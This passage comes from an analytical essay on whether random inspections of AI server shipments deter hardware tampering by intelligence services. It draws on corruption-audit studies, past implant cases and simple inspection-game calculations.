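The Brazilian figures count only the corruption that auditors found, so a mayor who learned to hide it better would appear to have become more honest. Avis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule this out. Olken avoided the problem when measuring stolen materials by sending separate engineers to do a survey that villagers didn't know about in advance.

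The audit designs may also explain some of the difference. Brazil's agency randomly selects which projects to examine and has varied the sectors it covers, so a mayor can't easily tell which money is safe to steal. Indonesia's audits had the same gap everywhere. A server buyer who always X-rays the main board and never the power supply would leave the same kind of predictable gap.

Danish taxpayers cheated very little on income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax office, because the independent record removed most of the opportunity. Audits and warning letters affected only self-reported income, where evasion was substantial. For servers, this supports spending on shipping records and attestation first, and using physical inspections for what those can't show.

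### What an intelligence service loses

Unlike a mayor, a state intelligence officer who alters hardware acts on orders, usually from another country, and has little reason to fear a court. If the threat of legal punishment really explains most of the Brazilian effect, we can infer little from its size about how much audits would deter spies.

The service still risks losing the technique. An implant that took years to develop may stop working everywhere once defenders know what it looks like, and they can find other copies by searching for the same component or radio signal. Investigators may also trace the part to a supplier, a warehouse worker or a front company that the service can't easily replace. If they identify the government responsible, it may face sanctions, diplomatic expulsions or retaliation.

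Of the attacker's losses, only the diplomatic one depends on someone identifying the attacker. The previous section's threshold of nearly 100% for an untraceable attacker is too pessimistic if other implants share the design. Suppose a service has ten more implants in place, each still worth G, and a published description lets the equipment's owners find half of them. The service loses 5G even if no one identifies it, and the threshold falls to 1/6, or about 17%.

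The buyer partly controls how much the attacker loses when an implant is found. If the buyer removes it quietly, the attacker's other ten implants keep working. Sharing the details with other laboratories and the manufacturer would cause the attacker most of the loss, even without a public announcement. The buyer may hesitate for fear of upsetting customers or a supplier it depends on, and investigators may ask it to wait while they watch the implant. Each delay reduces the attacker's loss.

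The service can protect itself by designing a different implant for each target, but this raises its costs. If a separate design costs 0.3G and the loss on discovery is close to zero, the threshold is about 70%. That is well below 100%, but a programme that inspects a small sample probably couldn't reach it.

Diplomatic fallout may deter an agency less than it appears to, because others can bear the damage. After the NSA's interceptions became public, for example, Cisco had to reassure its customers.

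### Whether exposure has changed behaviour

Publicly exposed hardware operations are too few, and too different from one another, to settle this. The NSA case is a poor test because the leak didn't reveal how the implants worked, so the technique may still have been usable. No public record shows whether the NSA changed anything.

US authorities were reportedly hiding trackers in AI server shipments by 2025, 11 years after the interceptions became public. If the anonymous sources are right, the earlier embarrassment didn't deter the government from hiding devices in other people's hardware. But the trackers had a different purpose, and the people who approved them may have expected little criticism for catching smugglers.

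The day after Hezbollah's pagers exploded, some of the group's walkie-talkies exploded during screening. Whoever controlled them may have decided to use them before they were found. If a laboratory finds one implant in a running cluster, the attacker might likewise activate the rest for sabotage, so the laboratory should isolate the affected network before telling anyone outside a small group.

The Supermicro allegations can't be used to measure deterrence, because nobody has publicly established that an operation took place. Public cases in general also overrepresent attackers who weren't deterred, because an operation that an intelligence service cancelled for fear of inspection leaves nothing to expose.

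### Deterrence or redirection

Random inspections may deter tampering because altering hardware is slow and expensive, and a single discovery can ruin other operations. An intelligence service may be unwilling to risk a valuable technique on a target that inspects 10% of its servers. The Brazilian experiment with 120 municipalities also suggests that people respond to the risk of an audit even when it is far from certain.

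Inspections might push an intelligence service towards other methods rather than deter it. If its government has told it to obtain a model's weights, it still has those instructions when tampering with hardware is risky, unlike a mayor, who can stop stealing and keep a salary. The service could instead hack the network, bribe an administrator or alter a replacement part.

The inspection game can include this choice. Suppose a hardware attack has G = 100 and L = 100, and the service's best alternative, bribing an insider, is worth 40 on average. With no alternative, the service would give up at d = 50%. With one, it switches as soon as the hardware attack is worth less than 40, which happens at

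d = (100 − 40) / (100 + 100) = 30%

With one altered server in 12,500 and a perfect test, that means 3,750 inspections instead of 6,250. The attacker gives up on altering hardware sooner but still targets the buyer by other means, and inspecting more servers after that does nothing more to stop this attacker.

The buyer is safer if the alternative, bribery, is worth only 40 because it fails more often. But if bribery works just as well and is worth only 40 because it costs the service more, the buyer still loses the same weights.

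If a well-funded intelligence service has chosen one laboratory and has several ways in, audits seem more likely to make it switch to another way in than to deter it. Audits are more likely to deter a service that can pick another target, or one whose only practical route is hardware, as might be the case for a cluster with no outside network connection. This is a judgement about motives, since none of the experiments involved spies.

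Better evidence would have to cover several routes of attack at once. If some laboratories announced random inspections and others didn't, deterrence would mean fewer hardware attacks at the laboratories that inspect, without a rise in attempted bribes, intrusions or altered repair parts. A rise in those would mean that attackers had switched routes. Researchers would also need a measure of tampering that didn't depend on the ordinary inspections, much as Olken needed separate engineers. They could get one by ordering decoy deliveries under a laboratory's name and examining every machine with every available test.

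There are probably too few deliveries for a proper experiment. Suppose attackers tamper with 10% of deliveries and announced inspections reduce this to 7%, a fall similar to the one in Indonesia. Researchers would need about 1,350 deliveries in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, even if they detected every attack. A leaked planning document or a defector's account might be more useful, especially if it explained why an intelligence service had dropped a hardware operation and what it did next.

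Finding no implants doesn't show whether audits deterred attackers or led them to bribe an administrator instead, because inspections would be clean in both cases. Clean results are slightly better evidence against a third possibility, that attackers kept planting implants. If inspectors had a 10% chance of detecting each attack (d = 10%) and there was one attack a year, they would still find nothing in ten years about 35% of the time. If their tests couldn't detect the implants at all, they would never find anything.
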